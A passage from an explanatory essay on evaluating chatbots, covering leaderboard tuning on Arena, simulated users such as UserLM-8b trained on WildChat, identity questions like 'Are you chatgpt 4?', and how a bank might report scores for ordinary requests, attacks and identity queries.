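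Developers can also tune their models to Arena's visitors. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. It also found that companies with closed models received more of the visitors' data. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes a model look better than it is, and training on the visitors' prompts can raise its score without helping people who write differently.

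### Simulated users who learned from a public log

Developers who lack real users can have a model play the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues trained such a model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 English conversations from WildChat. They first removed near-duplicates, including one prompt template that appeared in 81,196 conversations. That template probably came from a script, and UserLM-8b would often have imitated it if the duplicates had stayed in the training data.

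The team then had GPT-4o solve mathematics and programming problems for simulated users. It succeeded 74.6% of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues conclude that more realistic users make the task harder. UserLM-8b does write more like a person, in that it varies its wording more and ends conversations at more appropriate points.

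Some of the drop occurred simply because UserLM-8b left out information. The mathematics problems required every piece of information, but UserLM-8b conveyed only 76.5% of it, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o. The success rate in mathematics fell from 85% to 46%, while in programming it fell only from 70% to 63%. Real people leave things out too, but someone who needs the answer will usually supply a missing number when the chatbot gets stuck.

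It is unclear whether simulated users inherit the habit of asking a model what it is. They probably do to some degree, because they learn to write whatever is common in the log. But UserLM-8b also receives a short description of what the user wants, such as travel tips for Algeria, which should keep it on the subject. For the problem-solving experiment, the team also discarded messages of fewer than three words, which would remove a bare "hi".

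*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from WildChat in which a real user asks "Are you chatgpt 4?" and, after an evasive answer, "What version are you". One simulator continued the same conversation with "What can you do?" and another with "How can we make you the me?" These are single examples from general models not trained specifically on WildChat, so they don't show whether a simulator trained on WildChat inherits its users' questions about the model's identity. A researcher could test this with UserLM-8b, which is public, by having it write 10,000 opening messages without a description of the user's aim and comparing the share of such questions with WildChat's.

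A developer who tests a help line with simulated customers should first count how often they ask about the model's version. If they ask as often as WildChat's users did, the test will partly measure how the help line treats hobbyists.

### Reporting the scores

A developer's report should first name the target population as narrowly as possible. A bank might write "customers who open the help-line chat in the first three months, including those who have just had a fraud alert". *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) states the population for its vote-based ranking, adjusting for voters' age, ethnicity and politics and weighting the results to match a census. That is clearer than using votes from unspecified visitors, but the bank's customers differ from the general public, and a census doesn't record why people write to a chatbot.

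The bank should then report separate scores for ordinary requests and for deliberate attacks, each with its number of conversations and margin of error. It should score identity questions separately from both, because nobody can reliably tell which of them are tests, and each wrong guess would affect one of the other two scores. The bank should take the wording of identity questions from its own customers where possible, because hobbyists may phrase them differently. It should also include accusations such as "Definitely a bot", which *REALITYTEST* treats as a direct identity query even though it isn't a question.

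If the bank needs one overall number, it should state the share of tests it assumed and the share at which its decision would change, which was one in six for the hypothetical Systems A and B. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people do something similar with Arena's votes by choosing subjects, setting their weights and watching the ranking change. The tool, which ten practitioners tried, has no category for test messages, so users can give less weight to votes about programming but not to votes from people who are only trying out the models.

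After the launch, the bank can run the same graders on real conversations, as OpenAI did, and replace its assumed share of tests with the measured share. Identity questions will take the longest to check. If they appear in 1% of conversations, the bank needs about 20,000 conversations to collect 200. If the model handles 90% of those well, the standard error of that rate is about two percentage points.
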